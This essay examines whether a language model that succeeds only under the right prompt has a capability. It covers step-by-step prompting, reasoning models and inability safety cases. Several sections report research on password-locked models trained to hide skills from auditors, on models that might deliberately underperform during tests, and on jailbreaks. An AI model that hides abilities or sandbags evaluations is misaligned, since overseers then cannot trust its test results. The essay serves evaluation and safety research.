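# When an AI model can do something only if asked in the right way: whether it has the capability, and what users can rely on

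## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models as assistants for writing, calculation, programming and research. How well a model does a task depends a good deal on how someone asks. It may fail when a person types the request plainly, but succeed when a tester adds a special instruction, supplies worked examples, connects it to tools, lets it compute for longer or retrains it lightly. These methods are called elicitation. Researchers disagree about whether a model that succeeds only with elicitation has the capability.

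### The step-by-step prompt of 2022

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. The model got 17.7% right on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems. When the researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step", its score rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, another set of word problems, adding the same sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

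The model first wrote out its working after the added sentence. The researchers then fed that working back to it, followed by the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number as its answer. In one example, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model answered 8 when it had to give the number of blue golf balls immediately, but reached the correct answer, 4, when it wrote out the steps.

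Could the model do the sums before anyone added the sentence? The sentence contains no arithmetic, and adding it did not change the model's parameters (the numbers set by training). On two collections of easier problems, which need no chain of steps, the model scored 74.6% without the sentence and 78.0% with it on one, and 72.2% without it and 69.6% with it on the other. So it could already do simple sums when asked directly, but it had trouble chaining them together. Smaller models gained little from the sentence, which suggests that it drew on something only the larger ones had. Kojima and colleagues took their results as a hint of "untapped" capabilities in large models.

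One could also answer no. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that the transformer, the design behind these models, cannot solve many problems that require successive steps in a single pass through the network. Each piece of text the model writes adds another pass, so the written working is part of the calculation, as it is for a student who needs pen and paper to solve a problem. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model had the ability but lacked the room to use it. But someone could accept these facts and still say that the model could not do the sums without its working, and that the sentence changed what it could do.

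The scores also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, almost as high as the famous sentence, while "Let's think" scored 57.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%. The baseline prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which an ordinary user would not type. That ending pushes the model to produce a number immediately, so the baseline score of 17.7% may understate what a customer would have got in 2022. Changing the closing phrase made a large difference in another of their tests, where the model had to tell whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. Without step-by-step working, it scored 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the lower score probably reflects the form of the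 answers more than any failure to follow the coin.

### How the technique became a default

Few people need the sentence today because developers have since trained models to write out their working before they answer, whatever the prompt. These are called reasoning models, and examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Millière and Rathkopf write that the extra training typically begins with selected examples of worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers that a program can check.

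OpenAI later advised users to leave "think step by step" out of prompts for its o-series of reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. Tests in *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) support this advice. The instruction gave reasoning models only marginal gains and made them take 20 to 80% longer. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more.

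Many users got the change without doing anything. Anthropic calls the working that its Claude models produce before an answer "thinking". A request that did not mention thinking ran without it on Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, the same request runs with thinking on Claude Opus 5. A developer who changed only the model's name in her code therefore got a new model and also had thinking turned on. If her results improved, she could not tell from that alone which of the two changes was responsible.

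Anthropic lists thinking as "always on" for the later Claude Opus 5.5, but how readily and how deeply the model thinks depends on a setting called effort. The default effort is medium for Opus 5.5, whereas it was high for Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model might skip thinking for simple queries at medium effort. A product's default behaviour is what it does with a plain prompt under the settings it ships with, and these examples show how much of an older elicitation method can become part of the default.

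Some older methods have become harmful. Anthropic tells developers moving to Opus 5 to delete instructions such as "check your work" from their prompts, because the model already checks itself and these instructions make it check too much. More reasoning does not always help, either. *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a paper on tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, reports a case in which the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was 36.3% below that of GPT-4o answering directly.

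### From a task to an input

A model receives a task only in the form of specific inputs. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the task item, such as the pair 23 and 34 in a test of addition. A prompting strategy is any rule that turns items into inputs. One rule turns the pair (x, y) into "What is x + y?"; another could turn it into a request for the sum of x and y. In these terms, Kojima and colleagues applied sixteen strategies to the same items.

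Software called a tokeniser then cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model proper is a mathematical function that takes the list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step converts the scores into probabilities, typically in this way:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. A sampling procedure picks the next token, the software adds it to the list, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Kojima and colleagues always took the top-scoring token, so their model gave the same answer to the same prompt every time. A product that draws at random from the probabilities can answer the same question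 correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

The harness is the surrounding software that manages the model's context, tools and repeated steps. A provider may also insert instructions before the user's first message, filter inputs and outputs, and connect the model to a search system or a program that runs code, often without users seeing any of this setup.

A test's background conditions are everything about it other than the task itself. Harding and Sharadin include the tokeniser and the sampling procedure among them, and use "model" only for the bare function. They regard that boundary as a convention, and suggest that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. By that rule, step-by-step working was a background condition in 2022, but it is now closer to being part of the model when a model's thinking is always on. People who disagree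 about what "the model" can do may have drawn this boundary in different places.

Who sets these conditions depends on how a person accesses the model. Harding and Sharadin observe that someone using a web application usually controls only the prompt, while the provider fixes everything else. In some customer-service systems, the customer only picks from a menu, and the software writes the prompt.

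A developer who connects her own program to the model has more choices. With Claude Opus 5, she can set the effort, add or remove tools, limit the length of the output, and turn thinking off if effort is set to high or lower. She cannot adjust the temperature, because Anthropic's service has rejected any non-default value since Opus 4.7. In programming work, effort affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how much of a long task it does before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*.

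### Two distinctions about ability

The word "can" is ambiguous even when it applies to people. Harding and Sharadin use the example of a baseball player, Jian. "Jian can hit a home run" describes a general ability, not tied to a particular occasion, and it may stay true on a day when he misses every ball. "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is about one occasion, so its truth also depends on the pitcher and the state of Jian's shoulder. Developers usually announce general abilities, but a person with a particular question wants to know whether the model can answer it on that occasion.

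Deployment-specific ability lies between the two and means being able to succeed under the conditions of one actual deployment. Harding and Sharadin imagine that an auctioneer employs a man called Kevin to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin has no general skill at this, but he has seen every vase that comes through the auction house and remembers which are genuine. He is perfectly good at the job for the auctioneer's purposes, as long as no unfamiliar vase arrives.

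The other distinction, between competence and performance, goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can have either competence or good performance without the other, just as a student may fail an examination through anxiety despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating despite knowing nothing.

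Both students have parallels among language models. Harding and Sharadin report that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on it would be weak evidence of causal reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe the opposite case, from research on grammar. Models often did worse when researchers asked them which of two sentences was better English than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. The models had the grammatical knowledge, but the extra demand of judging the sentences interfered with their use of it.

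For this reason, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn an inference from either a success or a failure. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers are far more willing to doubt a success than a failure. The complaint seems fair, but their definition doesn't fully specify what counts as "ideal conditions". Most teachers would let an anxious student take an exam in a quiet room, but fewer would let her use a calculator in a mental arithmetic test. It is not obvious which of these a step-by-step prompt resembles.

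### Five answers, and what depends on them

If a model succeeds only when someone asks in the right way, does it have the capability? The literature supports at least five answers.

- One reliable elicitation suffices: the model has the capability if it succeeds consistently under some set of background conditions, however unusual.
- The model has the capability if it would succeed were it to try, in a technical sense of "try" that does not require a mind.
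- The capability is a capacity inside the model, and test scores are only evidence of it, sometimes misleading evidence.
- The model has the capability only if its success holds across the ordinary ways in which people use it.
- The claim is incomplete, and so neither true nor false as it stands, until the speaker names the conditions.

The choice matters to anyone deciding whether to trust an output. Reliance here means acting on a model's output without independently checking it. Suppose that in 2022 a shopkeeper had read that text-davinci-002 could solve arithmetic problems of several steps, and had asked it for a total and nothing else. The claim was defensible on the first answer, given the 78.7%, but her request was close to the one that scored 17.7%. She needed the success rate for requests like hers, which the word "can" does not specify. Even with "Let's think step by step" added,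 the model got about six in ten GSM8K problems wrong, so adding that sentence would not have let her rely on its answers to similar problems.

Someone worried about misuse has a different need. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful output such as hate speech, it may be a concern if the model produces it in even one situation. An average over ordinary requests would do little to reassure that person, who therefore has good reason to prefer the first answer, while the shopkeeper has good reason to prefer the fourth, or the fifth, which requires the conditions to be stated.

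She would also find it hard to work out her own conditions, because providers change them. When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic automatically moved users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to an effort level called xhigh if they had never chosen one, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. The change may well have improved their results, but a user who had already tried the tool on her own work now had evidence about settings that no longer applied. The model's working has also become harder to inspect. In 2022 it appeared in the output, where a reader could find the faulty step. On Opus 4.7 and later models, Anthropic omits the text of the thinking unless the developer asks for a summary.

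## The view that one reliable elicitation is enough

Harding and Sharadin give the first of the five answers a precise form. The evaluator first decides what counts as doing X, by choosing a range of test items and a rule for marking the answers. Then:

M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which M reliably does X across those items.

They call this the orthodox analysis, after a standard philosophical account of the word "can". They think most people who build and test models assume something like it, though they themselves add a further condition.

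The definition requires only "some" set of conditions, so a failed prompt does not show that a model lacks a capability. A tester who asked text-davinci-002 only for immediate answers would have reported that it could not do multi-step arithmetic. On the orthodox analysis, her report would have been false because a better prompt existed, even if she did not know of it. The conditions under which a model succeeds may be ones no user would think of. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which changing only the tokeniser significantly improved scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

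The word "some" also affects comparisons between models. If two models respond best to different prompts, giving both the same prompt may disadvantage one of them. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend finding the best conditions for each model and comparing those scores. HELM, a large comparison of language models from 2022, deliberately used the same prompts for every model, on the grounds that prompting is something users do. Its scores may be closer to what users got, but they are a poorer guide to what each model could do at its best.

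### Why "reliably" is needed

If having a capability did not require succeeding reliably, almost any machine would have almost every capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a machine called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws each token at random from the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the answer to "What is 23 + 34?" takes two of them, one for "57" and one to end the message. UNIFORM gives that answer about once in 2.5 billion attempts, but nobody would say that it can add. For the same reason, a single hand-picked success is weak evidence that a real model has a capability.

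The definition sets no threshold for reliability, and Harding and Sharadin let it vary with the capability. With the step-by-step sentence, text-davinci-002 solved most of one set of word problems but fewer than half of another. Someone who holds the orthodox view could reasonably say that the model could solve the first kind of problem, and that nobody had yet shown it could solve the second.

Searching for good conditions can also produce a high score by luck. On a test of ten questions with four options each, a machine that picks at random gets eight or more right about once in 2,400 tries. If a tester runs it under 5,000 different prompts, she should expect about two such scores. Harding and Sharadin count the random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices) as part of the background conditions, so on a literal reading a lucky seed might seem to satisfy the definition.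 The tester can check for luck by running the winning conditions again on new questions, where the guessing machine will fall back to about 25%. A best-case score that nobody has rechecked may be partly luck. Even a score that survives the recheck can come from the wrong source, such as memorised answers, which is why Harding and Sharadin add their further condition.

### The argument from safety testing

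The best case for the orthodox view comes from people who test models for dangerous abilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what anyone could get it to do. Many people will try, and the first to find a prompt that works can publish it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point out that people regularly discover new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Current methods therefore give only a lower bound on what someone might draw out. A test that misses an ability understates the risk and may lead the developer to release a model she should have held back.

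Testers can miss an ability for ordinary reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues mention research from 2022 in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They also worry about deliberate concealment, which they compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. A developer could train a model to do badly when an auditor is asking, or a future model might hold back during tests without being trained to.

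This is a good argument for assuming the worst when deciding what to guard against. It is less clearly an argument about what "can" means, since a cautious developer could guard against an ability without claiming that the model has it. But suppose someone finds a prompt next year that gets the model to write working attack software, and the model's parameters have not changed. It would be odd to say that the model gained the ability on the day someone found the prompt. It is more natural to say that the model already had the ability and the testers missed it, as the orthodox analysis implies.

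### Hiding a skill behind a password

Testers cannot normally check what they have missed, because nobody has a list of a model's undiscovered abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities and then trying to recover them.

They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill, gets the model to exhibit it. A capability the model possesses is hidden from anyone who does not know such a prompt, so it can be hidden from an auditor but familiar to the developer. This definition of possession is close to the orthodox analysis, except that it lets only the prompt vary and rules out some prompts.

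To make a password-locked model, the researchers trained it on two kinds of example:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

In the programming task, the strong answers came from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak ones from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. The DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B unless a password appeared before and after the problem. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

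On tasks that call for a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and fine-tuning could bring back skills that the researchers had locked with a different password.

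Poor demonstrations, taken from the weaker model Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked model did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its score with the password, however many examples it saw. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and hacking skills, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

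The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and after each round the researchers trained it on the best 64. The method recovered most of the programming skill. It did worse on competition mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at it that there were few correct answers to reward.

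In an extreme case, they locked a model so that it produced random tokens without the password, and reinforcement learning could not recover the skill at all. On the orthodox analysis, the locked model has the ability and UNIFORM lacks it, which seems right. But a tester who had neither the password nor good demonstrations could not tell the two apart from their outputs.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which probably made the skill easier to recover. In a separate experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later. The researchers also did not try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, as a developer trying to deceive an auditor might.

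Later training can also suppress a skill unintentionally. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that researchers had trained to reason using repeated solutions, and that stopped reasoning properly after a further stage of training. Making the models begin their working did not restore their reasoning, and neither did nudging them towards it. A few training updates on how to reason did restore it, even when the examples contained almost no mathematics. Such examples are unlikely to have taught the models mathematics, so the skill was probably still there. But no known prompt brought it out, so nobody has shown that the models possessed it in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. Harding and Sharadin would count the repaired model as a new one, and its success as only indirect evidence about the old one.

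### How much elicitation adds

If good elicitation adds only a little to a model's scores, a developer who tests with plain prompts will not be far wrong. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much many different techniques add. Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted every improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

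Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20-fold. Some of their other estimates follow.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
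|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompt | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
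| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never afford to train such a model could still improve one. The researchers therefore proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers would add protections before a model reached the level of ability considered dangerous, because someone would probably improve it after release.

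The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues estimated them from the papers that introduced the techniques, without running experiments of their own. Such papers tend to feature tasks on which the technique works, which probably pushes the estimates up, though many of the estimates are lower bounds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) later summarised the review as finding a gain of about 5 times, which is nearer the bottom of the estimates than the middle.

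METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, measured the gains directly by testing successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or answering questions with a web browser. A harness let the model act step by step. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release on 30%. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's later training, and outsiders found it hard to add much more. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service.

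The technique with the largest effect since then has been training models to reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimated that this improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using roughly 10 times the training compute would. Its estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, and it called them highly uncertain. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined.

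Developers now build that gain into their products, which leaves less for a clever prompt to add. The step-by-step sentence of 2022 added 61 points on one test. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. Five, ranging from a clause that gives the model a role to a procedure that makes it write three worked examples first, each added 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points, with no clear difference among them. They added nothing on models that already reason unprompted.

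A better harness can still make a large difference. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had AI models build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested it on 3,900 items. Its scores rose when it built its own harness, and more when a stronger model built one. Some of the gain came from the harness itself, since the best ones turned regularities in the test into fixed program steps. But the result supports the safety argument, because it suggests that each new model can help people get more out of older ones, including more than testers could get with every method available when they ran their tests.

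### Why denials are hard to justify

A tester can show that a model can do something by finding one set of conditions in which it repeatedly succeeds. Showing that it cannot would require ruling out every set of conditions, and there are far too many prompts to try. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability.

Developers still need such denials. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers were largely relying on inability arguments, often unstated, to assure people that their systems were safe. An inability argument claims that a system lacks a given capability even with every safeguard removed. Safety testing is the best reason for holding the orthodox view, and the view would undercut that testing if it made all such claims worthless.

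It doesn't quite do that, because a failed search is still evidence. Let p be the tester's probability, before she starts, that the model has the ability, and r the chance that her methods would bring the ability out if it were there. If she finds nothing, her probability should fall to

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If an evaluator starts out 50% confident that a model has an ability, and her methods find nine hidden abilities in ten, failing to find it should lower her estimate to about 9%. If her methods find only half, her estimate should still be about 33%. It should reach zero only if her methods never miss an ability. Trying many similar prompts may not help much, since they are likely to fail for the same reason.

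The strength of a denial therefore depends on r, and studies of password-locked models give some idea of how large r is. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the assumptions behind an inability argument, one of which is that fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability in question. Greenblatt and colleagues' results support that assumption more strongly where good demonstrations exist than where they don't. The argument also depends on testers being about as good as users at finding harmful strategies, and on the model staying incapable while people modify it after release. The last assumption looks the hardest to defend, because a new harness can make an old model more capable.

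Evaluators respond by reporting how much effort they put into elicitation. In its guide to testing for autonomous abilities, METR aims for elicitation that a small, experienced team could hopefully achieve within a month, and warns that the result may still be an underestimate. In its study of GPT-4, METR reported allowing 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the scores had levelled off, and spending only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. These details help readers judge how much a richer group, or a thief with a copy of the parameters, might improve on the result. METR also suggests adding a safety margin for such improvements. Its own extra 8 points are weak evidence for how large that margin should be, so the choice is largely a matter of judgement.

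Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer write out the whole chain of reasoning. The developer names the ways the model might help an attacker, picks test tasks to stand in for them, reports the results, gives evidence that the testing followed best practice, and lists "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support the claim. Google DeepMind has made a broadly similar case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The company claims that such harm would take both great skill at stealth and awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model falls short on tests of these abilities. If both are necessary, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the company for being unusually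 open about its argument, including some of the ways it could fail.

When a team says a model cannot do X and describes how hard it tried, it has shown only that it did not get the model to do X with its tools and budget. That can still be more useful than a claim of ability to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. If a skilled team tried every technique it knew, including a plain prompt, and the model still failed, a shopkeeper who types the plain prompt should expect failure too. If the team succeeded, she would still need to know how.

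## The view that a model can do what it would do if it tried

A model can answer a sum correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks it what 23 + 34 is. It answers 57, which is correct. If she instead tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it may also answer 57 by chance. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add, because each time it was doing something else that happened to produce the right number.

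A badly chosen test could make this kind of accident look reliable. If every sum on the test came to 57, a model told to always output 57 would get full marks. The orthodox analysis requires only reliable success under some set of conditions, so it would imply that this model can do the sums. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers found that three crude rules, such as saying yes whenever the two statements shared enough words, largely explained its success. BERT did worse when they wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer.

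Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to count only the cases in which the model was trying to do the task, in a sense of "trying" that does not require a mind. On their view, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Philosophers have argued about the same idea in people for more than a century, and some of their objections also apply to models.

### The idea in philosophy

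*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) gives an example that shows why the idea is attractive. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. She might do it by luck, but few people would agree that she can. She can, however, say the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", even though she is about as unlikely to say it as to hit the bullseye. So how likely Susie is to do something doesn't settle whether she can do it. She can say the sentence because she would succeed if she tried, whereas she might try to hit the bullseye and miss.

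G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. He was concerned only with the sense of "can" that matters to free will. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, describes how later philosophers extended the proposal to abilities in general and replaced choosing with trying, partly because people do many things without first choosing to. The result is known as the conditional analysis:

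S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X.

J. L. Austin raised the problem of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Yet most people would say he was able to hole it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, a defender can reply that the golfer has the general ability to hole such putts, and that the analysis is only about what he could do on that occasion. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by requiring only reliable success, which one miss does not rule out.

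Keith Lehrer made a more damaging objection in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of sweets containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hands, so the conditional is true: if he chose to take one, he would succeed. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he seems to lack the ability to take one. Roderick Chisholm had made a similar objection, and by the early 1970s most philosophers had given up on the analysis.

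This view came back in the 2000s, when Michael Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and others compared abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A crystal glass stuffed with foam will not break if someone strikes it, but it is still fragile. "It would break if struck" is therefore a poor definition of fragility, and the problem with the old view of ability may likewise have been its simple conditional, not the link between ability and trying. Fara proposed that a person has an ability in certain circumstances if and only if she has a disposition to do the thing when she tries to in those circumstances. This fits a golfer who misses now and then. Whether it helps with the red sweets is less clear, and Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the new version shares some of the old one's problems.

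Mandelkern and colleagues change the analysis differently, by allowing what a person tries to do to differ from what she ends up doing. On their version, S can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that, if S tried to do that, S would do X. This accounts for a man who can breathe normally for the next five minutes but would breathe oddly if he tried to, because he would breathe normally if he tried to do something else, such as work on a paper. They suggest that an action is usually available if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way to reach the goal. Taking a red sweet would not be a reasonable choice for someone with a severe phobia, so they can say that he is unable to take one.

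Their account also gives knowledge a role. They imagine a plane that is losing height, with a hundred buttons on its console. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. Lizzie can press any button but doesn't know which is the right one. If she told the crew that she could turn on the autopilot, they would be right to blame her afterwards. Yet a bystander who knew the right button could truthfully say that she can do it and just has to press the seventh. Mandelkern and colleagues accept both ways of speaking, because we can judge what Lizzie can do either by what she knows or by the facts.

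A user is in much the same position as Lizzie if her model would succeed at a task with a prompt she has never heard of. In one sense she can get the model to do the task, but that is not much use to her. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a person can do with a model from what the model can do, and they leave the question about the person for other work.

Kittle thinks the repair fails. He supposes that the man doesn't know he has the phobia. The man could then reasonably decide to take a red sweet, and only afterwards find himself unable even to try. The action counts as available, so the analysis wrongly implies that he can take one. Kittle also argues that the approach is circular. In these accounts, trying to do something is the action itself under another description, not a separate event before it, so asking whether someone can try is asking the original question again. Any extra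 condition meant to answer that question will either fail or make the part about trying unnecessary. In *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, Kearl and Wallace (2024) similarly object that the best recent accounts take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, which are things a person does directly, such as closing her eyes.

### A test for trying

Harding and Sharadin do not need to settle what "can" means for people. They want a definition that is useful for testing models, and theirs adds a condition to the orthodox analysis:

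On this view, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, across the test items, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing that task.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the part about explanation. They judge an explanation by how well it predicts what the model would output if the input were different. In their practical test, an output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't. The table applies this test to addition and lists the expected results.

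| Prompt | Answer | If 23 becomes 24 | If "+" becomes "plus" | Attempt at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for 23 + 34 | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Says to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Says to output a random number from 50 to 60, then asks for 23 + 34 | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No |

The tester can check a rival explanation in the same way. If she suspects that the model is only repeating the number in its instructions, she can change that number and see whether the answer changes to match. She can then change the word "output" to "say", which should not affect the answer.

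An attempt does not have to succeed. Suppose a model answers a sum with 56, changes its answer to 57 when the 23 in the sum is changed to 24, and gives the same answers however the tester words the question. If those answers are wrong, the model is trying to add and failing. The condition is useful because it separates a model that is bad at a task from one that is doing something else.

But the two-part test is too easy to pass. A model that always multiplied the two numbers would answer 782 to every wording of the question, and 816 if 23 became 24. Its answers would pass as attempts at addition, although Harding and Sharadin say that outputs better explained by multiplication are not attempts to add. The tester therefore has to check what the answer changes to as well as whether it changes. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way of applying their definition, and admit that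 it will not work for every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is almost nothing irrelevant to vary.

### Throwing out the non-attempts

A tester can use the test for trying to measure whether a model can do X. She first decides what counts as doing X, fixes the test for trying, and prepares many test items. She then runs the model on every item under several sets of background conditions and discards the outputs that fail the test for trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it can do X. Otherwise, it can't.

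Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty are attempts, of which 57 are right, and the other 40 are refusals or answers to some other question. The ordinary score is 57%. The conditional score, which counts only attempts, is 57/60, or 95%. When non-attempts never count as correct, the two scores have a simple relation:

ordinary score = share of answers that are attempts × success rate on attempts

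Here that is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A second model that attempted all 100 and got 57 right would have the same ordinary score, but it would be much worse at the task, and a developer would need to fix a different problem.

The tester has to decide in advance what counts as trying, because explaining away failures is tempting. If she decided after seeing the three wrong answers that the model hadn't been trying on them, she could report a score of 100%.

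Suppose a second model attempts only three of the 100 items and gets all three right. Its conditional score is 100%, higher than the first model's, but the evidence is far weaker. A model that succeeds on only half its attempts would get three out of three about one time in eight, but would almost never get 57 out of 60. The three items may also have been unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin say that testers should be wary of claiming an ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of items, and that more attempts give better evidence.

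The same caution applies to the first model if it is more likely to attempt questions that are easy for it. A model that declined every hard question could score 95% on the rest, and that score would be little evidence of how well it could answer the hard ones. The conditional score also doesn't measure how often a customer will get a correct answer. If the 40 failures were refusals, someone who sent the same requests under the same conditions would still receive a correct answer only 57% of the time. Harding and Sharadin accept that people often care how frequently a model will do something in practice, and recommend measuring and reporting how likely it is to try.

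### How prompts and training change the score

Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to explain why different prompts help. Putting solved examples before a question works partly by showing the model what the task is. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a film review by writing more of the review. If several reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" come first, it is more likely to supply a label. The examples mostly increase the share of answers that are attempts. A step-by-step prompt, they argue, doesn't change that share but makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

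The division is useful, but it may be less neat in practice. When text-davinci-002 had to answer the juggler problem immediately, it gave 8, the number of golf balls, instead of the number of blue ones. That could be a failed attempt at the whole problem or a successful attempt at the first half of it. A tester could check by making a quarter of the golf balls blue instead of half. If the model still answered 8, it was ignoring a relevant fact, and by Harding and Sharadin's test it was not attempting the problem. In that case, the step-by-step sentence would have changed whether the model tried.

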